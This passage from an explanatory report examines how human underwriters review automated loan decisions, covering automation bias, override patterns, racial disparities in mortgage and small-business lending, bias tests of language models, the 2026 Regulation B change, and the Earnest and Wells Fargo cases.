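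The 15.7 comes from the two error rates, 0.227 is the average default rate, 0.773 is the share of borrowers who repay, and 0.016 is the difference to detect. A bank that refers 1,500 applications a month and approves 60% of them would make 450 loans a month in each group, so it would need two years of lending, plus time for defaults to appear. A bank with 100 referrals a month would need thirty years of lending. Small banks could get an answer only by pooling their results, perhaps through their software vendor.

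## Whether reviewers keep using their own judgement

Splitting referrals at random would show a bank whether its underwriters helped during the trial, but not how they will behave after two years of watching the software get most files right. Green's case against relying on human oversight and the banks' case for referring exceptions both depend on that later behaviour.

### Trusting the software too much or too little

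Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. The opposite mistake is to override a sound answer for no good reason. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, call the habit behind it automation neglect, meaning that people give the machine's evidence less weight than it deserves. A standard model from economics covers both with a single number, α:

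odds of repayment = odds from the underwriter's own reading × (strength of the software's evidence)^α

The strength of the evidence is how many times as common the software's score is among borrowers who repay as among borrowers who default. At α = 1 the underwriter weighs it correctly. Suppose the score is nine times as common among those who repay, and the underwriter's own reading gives even odds of repayment. The combined odds of repayment are then 9 to 1, or a 10% default probability, so the underwriter should approve the earlier loan, which breaks even at a default probability of 13.8%. At α = ½ the combined odds are 3 to 1, so the underwriter sees a 25% default risk and wrongly refuses the loan.

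Suppose a phone call turns up bad news, and the underwriter's own odds of repayment fall to 1 to 9. Weighed correctly, the two sources cancel out, so the default probability is 50% and the loan should be refused. An underwriter with an α of 2 still gets 9 to 1 and approves it.

The sum is also wrong when the underwriter's reading isn't independent of the software's. If both come from the same credit report, an underwriter who adds them as if they were separate counts each missed payment twice.

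Experts often give software too little weight. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, cite studies in which doctors, judges and supply-chain workers discounted its advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information did. Chen and colleagues suggest that officers at the Zhejiang lender may change recommendations partly to show their worth and keep their jobs. Overriding the software loses money wherever it makes better decisions, as it did in *Rise of the Machines*, where its loans earned about a tenth more profit than the underwriters'.

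The same reviewer can make both mistakes on different files. Jung, of the University of Illinois, found that loan officers using generative AI were more likely to follow its suggestion to approve a weak application if the application carried a male name.

### Why rare errors are harder to notice

Suppose a full check takes an underwriter 15 minutes. If the software is wrong on one file in four, the underwriter finds an error every hour on average. If it is wrong on one file in twenty, finding an error takes five hours on average, so the underwriter will be tempted to stop checking.

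Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models this formally for someone who screens job candidates with software. The reviewer loses C by checking a candidate and 1 by making a wrong decision. The reviewer therefore checks only when the probability that the candidate is good, given the software's output, is between C and 1 − C, which is Chow's rule applied to the reviewer's own effort. More accurate software gives more extreme probabilities, so the reviewer checks fewer candidates. The reviewer checks everyone if the software is useless and no one if it is perfect, and the final decisions are less accurate in between. The model assumes that a check always reveals the right answer, which is not true of an underwriter's review.

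Dell'Acqua then tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters. Each judged 44 applications for a software engineering job, based only on the candidate's mathematical ability. The applications described real people who had taken an international skills test, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Some recruiters had no AI help. Others had an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always, and they knew which. The first 12 applications were for practice, and recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy on the rest.

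Both imperfect AIs helped, but recruiters judged more accurately with the AI that was 75% accurate than with the one that was 85% accurate. They spent longer on each application, viewed more of it and followed the AI less often. The gap in accuracy was statistically significant on a ten-point scale that included the recruiter's confidence, but not on the yes-or-no decisions. So the evidence that the better AI reduced effort is stronger than the evidence that it caused more wrong decisions. Most of the gain with the weaker AI came from experienced recruiters. They did worse than novices when the AI was always right, because they kept overruling it.

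Even people who are trying hard miss rare things. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes the prevalence effect, in which people miss what they are looking for more often when it appears in no more than about a tenth of the images. Psychologists have found this effect in airport security staff and in breast cancer screening. An underwriter looking for forged payslips has a similar job.

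Bank leaders have the same worry, which Crosman's June 2026 report calls automation complacency, but it comes with no count of missed errors.

The risk that reviewers stop using their own judgement is probably greatest outside the referral queue. Of the 6,000 automatic approvals in the example month, about 240 go bad, so someone who spot-checks them reads 24 good loans for every bad one. Doubtful files give a reviewer more to find. No bank would buy worse software to keep its reviewers attentive, but it can reward them for careful work. Dell'Acqua suggests stronger incentives, and Jung found that performance pay made loan officers screen applications more carefully.

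### What reviewers do with the software's reasons

Another way to keep people thinking is to show them why the software reached its answer. *The Power of Disagreement*, the microloan experiment by Tian Lu and co-authors described earlier, tested this by having evaluators work with an algorithm, given few or many facts about the applicant and with or without the algorithm's reasons. Evaluators and algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone, by a margin that varied across the four conditions.

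Seeing the algorithm's reasons hardly changed how often evaluators disagreed with it, but it changed which recommendations they overrode. They got better at spotting files where the algorithm contradicted itself. In an invented example, the software refuses a hairdresser and lists six years at the same address and no missed payments as its main reasons. Overrides on such files tended to be right. Simply judging applicants differently from the algorithm produced more disagreement but no better results.

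Lu told ASU News that the corrections cut wrongful refusals without a significant rise in wrongful approvals. Lu gave no figures in that interview, so the warning against too much disagreement includes no safe override rate.

Software can also compare a score with its stated reasons, so a bank could refer applications to underwriters when the two conflict. Underwriters would then see some of the high-confidence mistakes that now go through without review.

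Explanations seem to help reviewers only when they also have fuller information about the applicant. Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, ran a related experiment with a large Asian microloan company. Neither extra information about applicants nor the machine's explanations, given alone, helped evaluators improve on the machine. Evaluators given both significantly reduced defaults compared with the machine deciding alone. Lu and Zhang think the combination made evaluators reconsider, so that noticing one new fact led them to others they had overlooked.

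Explanations can also narrow a reviewer's attention. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment that gave job counsellors at a public employment service a model's predictions. When an explanation drew attention to a feature that clashed with a counsellor's beliefs, the counsellor could fixate on that feature and neglect other relevant ones. Similarly, an underwriter who thinks "recently moved house" is a poor reason to refuse a loan may spend the whole review on that reason and never check the bank statements.

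### A yes or no instead of a probability

The form of the software's answer also matters. Dreyfuss and Hoong recruited 149 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years in the field. Each judged 50 past applications to Home Credit, an international lender whose repayment records were used to score the answers. The specialists saw the loan amount, the applicant's age, income and time in the job, and three credit scores, and they earned ten cents for each correct decision. They judged ten applications under each of five arrangements, in random order.

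| What the specialist saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| The software's probability of repayment | 70% |
| Whether that probability was above 30% | 69% |
| Whether it was above 50% | 74% |
| Whether it was above 70% | 67% |

Unaided specialists were barely more accurate than approving every applicant, which would have been right 66% of the time. Showing them the exact probability raised their accuracy by two percentage points, which could have been chance. Showing them a yes or no based on a 50% cutoff raised it by six points over no signal, four more than the exact probability did, and they spent about three seconds less per file than with the probability. The software alone was right 82% of the time.

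Showing specialists less information can keep a slight doubt from deciding a case. If the software gives an applicant a 55% chance of repaying, a specialist who sees that figure and has a slight doubt will refuse. A specialist who sees only "yes, above 50%" can't tell this applicant from one at 90%, so they give the prediction more weight and a slight doubt is no longer enough to refuse. The same happens in reverse just below the threshold. This works only if the threshold is where the decision should change, which is why thresholds of 30% and 70% did not help.

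The experiment was designed so that the specialists had no information that the software lacked, so departures from its answer were, on average, mistakes. Using the software alone would have worked best in this experiment. Dreyfuss and Hoong measured how to get people to follow a better forecaster, which fits the case of an underwriter who only rereads the credit report.

An underwriter who has information the software didn't use may need to see its estimate of the applicant's default probability. Suppose a phone call raises that probability by five percentage points. On the example loan, this should turn an approval into a refusal if the software's estimate was 10%, but not if it was 2%. A bare "yes" doesn't show the underwriter which case applies. Dreyfuss and Hoong's theory allows for people with extra information, provided that those who follow the message are much like those who don't.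 They also mention a study of online fact-checkers in which simplifying the signal didn't help.

A lender would also have to change the threshold. The 50% threshold was right in the experiment because participants were paid equally for avoiding either kind of error. On the example loan, a default costs far more than a lost customer, so the "yes" should start at about an 86% chance of repayment.

When offered a choice at the end, 69 specialists chose the full probability, 45 chose a yes or no, and 35 chose no help from the software. More than half of those 35 had good reason, because they had earned the most without it.

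### What a queue of exceptions does to underwriters

Once software handles the ordinary files, the reviewer sees an unusual mix of cases. Pesenti and colleagues found that software that learns when to defer to people sends them far too many cases of the rarer kind. In one set of chest X-rays, about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the software passed on a tenth of all images, it passed on between 38% and 48% of those with the condition. For a lender, the rarer cases are applicants who will default, so they will make up a much larger share of the referral queue than of all applications.

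They then had 226 people sort 150 pictures of galaxies each into smooth and not smooth. People given a lopsided mix were less accurate than those given an even one, and their extra mistakes were on the more common kind, whichever kind that was. Under the prevalence effect, the extra mistakes would have been on the rarer kind. Pesenti and colleagues think the better explanation is the test-taker's effect, in which students who have marked C four times running start to doubt the fifth C because they expect the answers to vary.

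Suppose 80 out of 100 referred applicants would repay. An underwriter who has approved nine in a row may look for a reason to refuse the tenth, and the bank would never see the mistake. This extrapolates a long way from a result about galaxies. The participants had no special training, and the explanation for the result rests on exploratory analysis. Underwriters also have months to get used to their queue. Still, it would cost a bank almost nothing to tell underwriters what share of referred borrowers have repaid in the past, as Dreyfuss and Hoong told their specialists.

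Reviewers can also lose skill gradually. Thomas warned about neglected training for new staff, but experienced people can get worse too. Dell'Acqua cites research on robotic surgery to support the claim that handing over too much work erodes skill.

According to Chen and colleagues, when the Zhejiang lender rebuilt human review after its fully automated years, it hired experienced officers from other financial institutions, none of whom had decided its loans before 2021. The old officers may have left, so this doesn't prove that anyone lost skill. But hiring from elsewhere works only while other lenders still train people on ordinary loans.

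Experience seems to matter when software can be wrong. In Dell'Acqua's study, it was the experienced recruiters who improved on the weaker AI. In Dreyfuss and Hoong's, newer specialists did worse than veterans when working without the software, but gained more from its signal. None of these studies followed underwriters long enough to measure how quickly they lose their skills.

The random sample of ordinary files, suggested earlier to measure how much underwriters add, would also help here by keeping them familiar with normal borrowers and making the queue less lopsided. Adding 150 ordinary files to the 1,500 referrals would take 37.5 hours a month at fifteen minutes each.

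### Telling real review from signing off

Human involvement can make a decision more persuasive without improving it. Yang and colleagues had bankers at a large German savings bank revise an AI's investment advice. The revisions left the average quality of the advice about the same, but customers followed the revised advice more closely than the AI's own, apparently because a banker's involvement reassured them. A bank's managers can be reassured in the same way, so they need evidence that reviewers are using their own judgement, whatever the law requires of reviewers.

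An override rate near zero suggests that reviewers are signing whatever they see, but careful reviewers would also have a rate near zero if the software were nearly always right. If the software is right on 90 of 100 reviewed files, a reviewer who catches every error and overrides nothing else will override 10.

| Reviewer | Overrides | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with everything | 0 | 90 |
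| Overrides ten files at random | 10 | 82 |
| Corrects five errors and spoils five good answers | 10 | 90 |
| Finds all ten errors | 10 | 100 |

Three of these reviewers have the same override rate but very different value to the bank, so the bank also needs to know how their overrides turned out.

On the example loan, approving people the software would refuse pays off only if at least 86% of them repay, while refusing people it would approve pays off if more than 14% of them would have defaulted. Underwriters should therefore need much stronger evidence to overturn the software's refusals than its approvals.

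The Zhejiang officers leaned the other way. They rarely refused loans the software had approved, but they did approve loans it had recommended refusing. Those approvals risk less money at this lender, which usually recovers its principal, but the bank should still ask whether targets explain the one-sided pattern. It needs records to answer that, and Chen and colleagues report that Chinese privacy law prevents this lender from keeping information on applicants it rejects, so nobody can check those refusals.

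Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Constraints and Financial Inclusion*, studied about 146,000 applications that 92 loan officers handled at a large Chinese bank in 2013 and 2014. Files ran to hundreds of pages, and the median review took 18 minutes. At that pace, the 19 applications an officer processed on a typical day would take nearly six hours, and the 27 or more processed on the busiest tenth of days would take over eight.

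An algorithm assigned files without regard to the officers' backlogs, so busy days came more or less by chance. Busier officers spent less time on each file, cut that time most for applicants without marks of status such as a steady salary or a home of their own, and rejected those applicants more often. Less favored applicants were also more likely to get boilerplate reasons for refusal. A bank can look for the same signs by comparing review times with workload and searching underwriters' notes for identical sentences.

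A short review can be a good one. Dell'Acqua's recruiters were less accurate when they spent less time, but Dreyfuss and Hoong's specialists were quicker and more accurate when given a yes or no than when given a probability. Review time is a more useful measure alongside a log of what the reviewer opened, which Dell'Acqua collected by hiding each section of an application behind a button. If the software referred a file because the payslip and the form disagreed, and the underwriter approved it without opening the payslip, the length of the review hardly matters.

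**Planted files.** A bank can slip files with known answers into the queue. Old loans with known outcomes are easy to find, but good underwriters will get many of them wrong because they can't foresee events such as a borrower's illness. Files with a definite mistake work better, such as the caretaker's $2,900 income entered as $9,200 or a court judgment that belongs to someone else.

Ten known mistakes are enough to expose a reviewer who signs off without checking, because someone who catches even three in ten has less than a 3% chance of missing ten in a row. Measuring skill takes more, since an underwriter who catches 14 of 20 has an estimated catch rate of 70%, give or take about 20 points.

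The recruiter experiment worked only because every application had a known answer. Without those answers, the recruiters with the better AI would just have looked efficient. No bank in these studies routinely planted files with known errors to check its underwriters. Planting also makes errors more common, which should make people better at catching them if the prevalence effect holds for loan files. A bank that plants many files would then help its underwriters stay alert but overestimate how many natural errors they catch.

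A bank can measure how much the software influences underwriters by recording their decisions before its answer appears. Suppose an underwriter agrees with the software on 70 of 100 files when deciding alone, and on 97 after seeing its answer. The software changed the underwriter's mind on 27 files. Where those changes led to loans, the bank can eventually tell from repayment whether they were improvements.

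Evidence is mixed on whether people also try harder when they must give their own opinion before seeing the score. Loan committees in Paravisini and Schoar's trial did work harder under this requirement. Dreyfuss and Hoong found no systematic difference in decisions when specialists stated their own estimate first. But only about one case in ten went without that early estimate, which left few cases to compare, and the specialists were already earning money on every answer.

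Recording a first opinion on every file adds work to each review. Dell'Acqua got a baseline for each recruiter with less work, by having them judge the first four applications without the AI. A bank could do the same continuously by withholding the software's answer on a few randomly chosen referrals each week. That would also provide some of the independent human decisions that learning-to-defer methods need and lenders rarely have.

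## Whether human review makes lending fairer

Human review makes lending fairer only if underwriters correct more of the software's unfairness than they add. Software can put a group at a disadvantage even without data on race or sex. An underwriter can read every file carefully and still give some applicants the benefit of the doubt more readily than others.

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people with the same finances differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact means applying a seemingly neutral rule that harms one group more than others, without a good enough business reason. An underwriter can commit either kind, while the main concern with software that has no data on race is disparate impact.

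### How unfairness enters

A model trained to imitate past lending decisions will repeat any prejudice in them. Training it on repayment avoids that, but the bank has repayment records only for people it approved. A model can also use data, such as an applicant's college or neighborhood, that tracks race closely enough to have much the same effect as using race itself.

Thin credit files can lower a group's approval rate even when the group repays as often as others and the model is perfectly calibrated for every group. Blattner and Nelson (2021) found in *How Costly is Noise?* that credit scores are less precise for minority and low-income applicants. Suppose 200 people would default in each of two groups of 1,000 applicants. The first group has full files, so the model can split it into 500 people with a 5% default probability and 500 with 35%. The second group has thin files, so the model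 gives everyone 20%. With the earlier cut-off of 13.8%, the bank approves half of the first group and nobody in the second.

The referral rule worked out earlier would send the whole second group to underwriters, since 20% is well inside the band from 8% to 50%. Review would make the outcome fairer if the underwriters could find out which applicants pay their rent on time.

Underwriters and loan officers can be unfair in which recommendations they override and in how much they help applicants complete their files. Incomplete files get more scrutiny. In US car lending, according to Khoei, software refers an application to an analyst if its data are incomplete or inconsistent. An applicant who got no help with the form is therefore more likely to depend on an analyst's discretion.

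### Mortgage lenders compared with race-blind software

The largest study of overrides and race covers nearly 9 million US mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) compares lenders' decisions with the recommendations of three government-related programs, including Desktop Underwriter. The programs don't use race or neighborhood, and a lender's underwriter can deny an application they recommend approving or approve one they don't.

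Lenders refused 18% of Black applicants and 8% of White applicants. The table gives this gap, in percentage points, for comparisons of increasingly similar applicants.

| What the compared applicants have in common | Black–White gap | Hispanic–White gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 3.1 |
| The software's recommendation | 4.3 | 2 |
| Also credit score, debts, loan-to-value ratio, income, county, lender and other details | 2 | 1 |

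If lenders had followed the software, the Black–White gap in approval rates would still have been about 9 points. Black applicants' credit scores were over 40 points lower on average, and they had heavier debts and smaller deposits. Race-blind software therefore doesn't produce equal approval rates, and it leaves a larger share of Black applicants than White applicants needing an underwriter to overrule it.

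The last row is the best estimate of what underwriters might add. Asian applicants also faced an unexplained gap, of 1.4 points. Lenders were more likely to refuse minority applicants after the software had recommended approval, and less likely to approve them when it hadn't. Still, a similar study of lending in the early 1990s found an unexplained gap of about 8 points, so the gap has shrunk a great deal.

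Bhutta and colleagues doubt that even the remaining gap is all discrimination. After the same adjustments, the software was 1.5 percentage points less likely to recommend approving Black applicants than White ones. Since it has no data on race, the Black applicants must have differed in ways the researchers couldn't observe, such as savings. The remaining gap was also close to zero at the most lenient lenders and larger at strict ones, whose loans tended to perform better than expected.

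That explanation is weaker for Hispanic and Asian applicants, because the software's unexplained gap for them was near zero. Their extra refusals would have to come from something that the lender considers but the software does not, such as how well an applicant documents their income. Lenders often attributed the unexplained refusals to "verification" or an "incomplete application", and in a survey of people who got mortgages, minority borrowers reported worse service. If a loan officer chases a missing payslip for one applicant and not for another, the second applicant's file is weaker when it reaches the underwriter, who can apply the same standard to both files and still refuse someone who should have been approved.

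NBER's older paper *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* reports that, from 2009 to 2015, in-person lenders rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than other comparable applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no such difference. Bhutta and colleagues object that this research lacked applicants' credit scores and other key underwriting data. They also found no clear evidence that unexplained gaps were smaller at online lenders.

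### The last week of the month

Loan officers guide applicants through the process, but underwriters make the decision. Employers commonly pay officers by volume and set monthly quotas, and one sample contract requires at least three loans or $600,000 of lending a month. An officer short of the quota late in the month therefore has a strong reason to finish a troublesome file.

Giacoletti, Heimer and Yu (2026), in *Temporal Focal Points and Economic Outcomes*, found that mortgage applications arrived steadily through the month, but about half of all loans closed in its last week. Using data from 2018 to 2022, they compared applicants with similar finances and the same software recommendation. In the first week, Black applicants' approval rate was 2.4 percentage points lower than White applicants', a difference equivalent to about 25 points of credit score. In the last week there was no gap.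 The gap narrowed more, by 3 to 3.3 percentage points, for officers who had ranked in the bottom half of their company by lending the month before.

A plausible reason is that officers put more effort into Black borrowers' files in the last week. In a survey of borrowers, Black borrowers more often had to refile paperwork, have a property valuation revised or clear up credit errors, all of which take an officer's time. In older data, loans to Black borrowers that closed in the last week also defaulted relatively less often, which suggests that officers weren't simply approving bad applications. Pay by volume led the car lender's underwriters to make bad loans just below the 125% limit, but here it seems to have led officers to finish files they had neglected.

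However, the data record the day a loan closed, not the day the lender approved it. If Black borrowers' files take longer, more of their loans will close late in the month, and that alone would make their approval rate look too low early in the month and too high at the end. Giacoletti and colleagues estimate that borrowers' reasons for closing late, such as saving on prepaid interest, explain less than half of the change, probably about a quarter. Slow paperwork may account for some of the rest.

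The paper replaces a 2021 version, *Using High-Frequency Evaluations to Estimate Discrimination*, which attributed at least half of the observed approval gap to officers' subjective judgement. The newer version gives more weight to officers' incentives and effort.

### Lending to Black-owned firms without credit risk

During the Covid-19 pandemic, the US government guaranteed about $800 billion of small-business loans through the Paycheck Protection Program. Private lenders chose which firms to serve but took almost no credit risk, so fear of default can't explain many of their rejections.

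Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, found that Black-owned firms got Paycheck Protection Program loans mainly from automated online lenders, especially in places with more racial hostility. An earlier version, *Racial Disparities in Access to Small Business Credit*, found that Black-owned firms were 12.1 percentage points more likely than other firms to use these lenders, after adjusting for location, industry, loan size and other factors. Black-owned firms were least likely to borrow from small and mid-sized banks. According to NBER's *Racial Disparities in Paycheck Protection Program Lending* (2021), subjective judgement was most likely to affect decisions at those banks.

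The most persuasive result is that traditional banks increased their lending to Black-owned firms after they automated their processing. Howell and colleagues say this happened because automation made small loans worth handling, let banks serve firms far from their branches, and took biased people out of the decision.

The software in this program processed applications and didn't have to predict who would repay. The study is therefore strong evidence that automation can widen access to loans when a lack of staff time or goodwill is the obstacle. It doesn't show that a model that predicts default would treat the same firms fairly.

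### Language models given loan files

In 2024, researchers at Lehigh University found that leading commercial language models recommended denying more Black mortgage applicants than otherwise identical White ones and charging them higher rates. *AI exhibits racial bias in mortgage underwriting decisions, researchers find* (2024) describes a simple remedy, instructing the model to avoid bias. Newer tests suggest that both the bias and the remedy's effectiveness vary by model.

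In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models on 8,373 real mortgage applications from neighborhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations, and on an altered version of each. The altered version kept the same income, loan and debts but replaced the neighborhood figures with those of a mostly White neighborhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level. Three of the four models refused the original applications more often. The gap was widest for Hispanic neighborhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the altered ones.

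The fourth model, Mistral-7B, refused both versions almost equally often but gave more reasons for refusing applicants from minority neighborhoods. A model trained further on financial text cited credit history more often for those applicants, although the application contained no credit history.

Instructions meant to reduce bias had mixed effects. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore neighborhood data cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. Under some of these instructions, the models also gave "Other" as a reason more often for minority neighborhoods, which gives the applicant nothing specific to dispute.

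The test was harsher than real lending because its prompt included the minority share of the neighborhood's population, which the mortgage programs leave out, and didn't include a credit score. A lender could start by removing the minority share and adding the credit score. The models were also small, and most weren't trained on the prompt format used in the test.

Tests that varied only the applicant's name had a different result. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave models 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant had a typically Black or White name, and found no gap in approvals or in the models' confidence. Their main model was Gemma-3-12B, and they repeated the core tests on others, including Llama-3.1-8B. A bank that tested that model only with names could have missed the neighborhood gap.

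Tripathy and Buckmann, who work at the Bank of England, then measured the average difference between a model's internal activity on the two kinds of name and added a multiple of that difference back in at its middle layers. This reversed nearly all decisions in some tests. The effect ran mostly in one direction, which differed between Gemma and Qwen. Small changes to a model's training or wording could also bring out the bias, so a model that passes a fairness test may need another after every adjustment.

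### Whether human checking corrected the bias

Neither of these 2026 studies included a human reviewer. A reviewer would have trouble noticing such gaps, because each one shows up only when someone compares two versions of a file, and an underwriter sees only one, with a plausible reason for refusal attached.

European Commission researchers Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues came closer to an answer, using simpler software, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a loan or a job. The loan applicants had earlier received money in a game and decided how much to send back. Professionals acting as lenders earned more if they chose applicants who had returned more.

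Some participants worked alone, and others got recommendations from one of two kinds of software. The first used gender and nationality and favored men and Germans, while the second left those fields out. Participants followed the first just as often as the second, even though the researchers had told them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Participants working alone favored women. That preference disappeared when they used the software that ignored gender, and they favored men when they used the discriminatory software. Favoritism by nationality persisted even with the fairer software, partly because Germans and Italians tended to prefer people of their own nationality.

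Participants often overrode the software, even when it clearly favored one applicant, but its bias still affected their choices. A high override rate therefore does not show that reviewers are removing bias. In follow-up interviews, professionals put their employer's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

The professionals had only a few euros at stake and had to choose between two people, whereas an underwriter usually judges one application at a time. But the result fits Jung's finding that loan officers were more willing to accept a language model's approval of a weak application when it carried a male name.

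Reviewers may still make lending fairer in other ways. *Better Together*, an article on human oversight in the EU's AI Act, counts accountability and empathy as parts of fairness. A reviewer could provide both to an applicant without correcting any bias.

### Earnest: a model and its underwriters

Human and machine unfairness can also reinforce each other. In July 2025, the student loan company Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million after the state's attorney general investigated its underwriting. The attorney general's *Assurance of Discontinuance* sets out the allegations and terms. Earnest denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, and no court ruled on them.

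Some of the allegations concern decisions by Earnest's underwriters. The company's written policy required a senior credit officer or committee to approve any exception to the model's recommendation. In practice, until 2018, underwriters could override the model on both approval and price. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no rule for weighing them, and they didn't have to record why they made an exception. For example, an underwriter could give better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. The attorney general alleged that some applicants in similar financial circumstances got different outcomes.

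Other allegations concern Earnest's software. Until September 2017, its model for refinancing student loans used the average default rate at the applicant's college, which made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to lose points than White ones. Until June 2023, a rule automatically refused applicants who had neither citizenship nor a green card, before anyone assessed whether they could repay. Earnest also allegedly never tested its models for disparate impact, and sent some applicants inaccurate reasons for refusal.

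Earnest's staff chose the variables and weights in its refinancing model largely by judgement. Earnest then allegedly designed its model for new student loans, at least in part, to replicate the earlier refinancing decisions. If so, automation carried the underwriters' inconsistencies into the new model.

Under its settlement with the Massachusetts Attorney General, the student loan lender Earnest must every year test its models and automatic refusal rules for unfair effects and, if it still uses underwriters, review their decisions. It must also control overrides, keep records of decisions for four years, and stop using college default rates, college rankings and the green card rule. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) presents the deal as a warning to other lenders, but neither it nor the settlement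 gives the size of the approval gaps or the number of people affected.

A bank reviewing underwriters' decisions needs to compare approval rates by race, because the overall rate doesn't show differences between groups. Suppose 400 White and 100 Black applicants score just below the cut-off, and underwriters approve 180 and 30 of them. The overall approval rate is 42%, but the rates are 45% for White applicants and 30% for Black applicants, a gap that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The bank should then compare the applicants' incomes and debts, and check which applicants staff had contacted about missing documents. Outside mortgages, US lenders generally can't ask about race, so they would have to estimate it from names and addresses, which makes the comparison less accurate.

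### The 2026 change to Regulation B

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in US lending, and Regulation B sets the detailed rules. From 1977, Regulation B recognized an "effects test". Under this test, a neutral practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be illegal, even if the lender didn't intend the harm, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet as well with a less unequal practice.

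The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the effects test in a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on 22 April and effective 21 July 2026. The rule amends Regulation B so that the test no longer applies under the Act. A neutral factor violates the regulation only if a lender designs or applies it as a stand-in, intending to favor or harm a group. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts lenders' special programs for disadvantaged groups.

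The CFPB based its case for eliminating disparate-impact liability from Regulation B mainly on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). According to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), the bureau concluded that the "best" reading of ECOA doesn't allow disparate-impact claims. Industry supporters added that the change reduces unnecessary burdens. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the change.

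NCLC, a consumer law group, makes the opposing case in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026). It notes that ECOA bans discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics, the same wording the Supreme Court relied on when it recognized disparate-impact claims in employment. Congress had that ruling in mind when it wrote ECOA's ban, and agencies applied the disparate-impact test for almost 50 years. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to overturn the rule, also arguing that the CFPB allowed only 32 days for comments and did an inadequate cost-benefit analysis.

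Bhutta and colleagues find that most of the gap in mortgage refusals reflects differences in measured credit risk, so they expect stricter enforcement to reduce it little further. But they also find that lenders often apply tighter standards than the software. Such standards, which disparate-impact law is meant to address, can disproportionately affect minority applicants and may be difficult to justify when the government bears most of the credit risk.

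Even after the change, a biased underwriter can still violate ECOA by treating similar applicants unequally. But when a default model has no data on race, there is usually no discriminatory intent to prove, so its unequal results are now much harder to challenge under federal law, except in housing.

| Complaint | Home loan | Other consumer loan |
|---|---|---|
| An underwriter refuses Black applicants and approves similar White ones | Illegal under ECOA and the Fair Housing Act | Illegal under ECOA |
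| A lender chooses a neutral factor in order to disadvantage a group | Illegal under ECOA and the Fair Housing Act | Illegal under ECOA |
| A neutral factor disadvantages a group, but nobody intended it | The Fair Housing Act may still allow a claim | Regulation B no longer supports a claim, but state law may |

The Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. Those claims remain available, although the housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own regulation on them. For other loans, courts could disagree with the CFPB's reading of ECOA because they no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute.

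State law matters more as a result. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) warns lenders that state fair-lending laws may still make them liable for unequal effects. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws, and New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders of their duties. Such a claim might resemble the one in the Earnest case, where the Massachusetts attorney general alleged that using college default rates broke ECOA and was also an unfair practice under the state's consumer protection law, which the CFPB can't rewrite.

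## How errors are found in loans that nobody reads

Regulators and courts can act on a bad pattern of decisions only after somebody notices it. Underwriters sometimes notice one in the files they read. But in the example month, software approved 6,000 applications and refused 2,500 without anyone reading them, so the bank needs other ways to find mistakes in those decisions.

Bad approvals take time to show. A caretaker whose $2,900 income was entered as $9,200 may use savings to keep up the payments for a year, during which the loan looks sound. Wrongful refusals never show up in repayment records, because a refused applicant has no loan to repay (the selective labels problem).

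Software errors also repeat. An underwriter who misreads a payslip makes one faulty loan file, but software that misreads an employer's payslip layout will do so every time until someone changes the code. If that affects 30 loans a month, the bank will have made 360 faulty loans within a year. Because these errors share a cause, anyone who identifies it in one file can usually find the rest.

### Wells Fargo's attorneys' fees

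Wells Fargo, one of the largest US mortgage lenders, used software to decide which struggling homeowners qualified for a modification, a change in the loan's terms that usually lowers the payments. For homeowners already in foreclosure, the calculation included attorneys' fees, which the software set too high.

Wells Fargo disclosed in an August 2018 quarterly filing that a software error had wrongly denied some customers mortgage modifications. The error affected loans in foreclosure between April 2010 and October 2015, and about 625 customers were wrongly denied modifications, according to HousingWire's *Wells Fargo reveals software error wrongly denied much-needed mortgage modifications*. The bank set aside $8 million for compensation, according to American Banker's *Wells Fargo sets aside $8M to cover loan-mod mistakes*. Three months later, it raised its count to 870 wrongful denials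 between March 2010 and April 2018, and about 545 of those homeowners lost their homes to foreclosure (Fortune, 2018).

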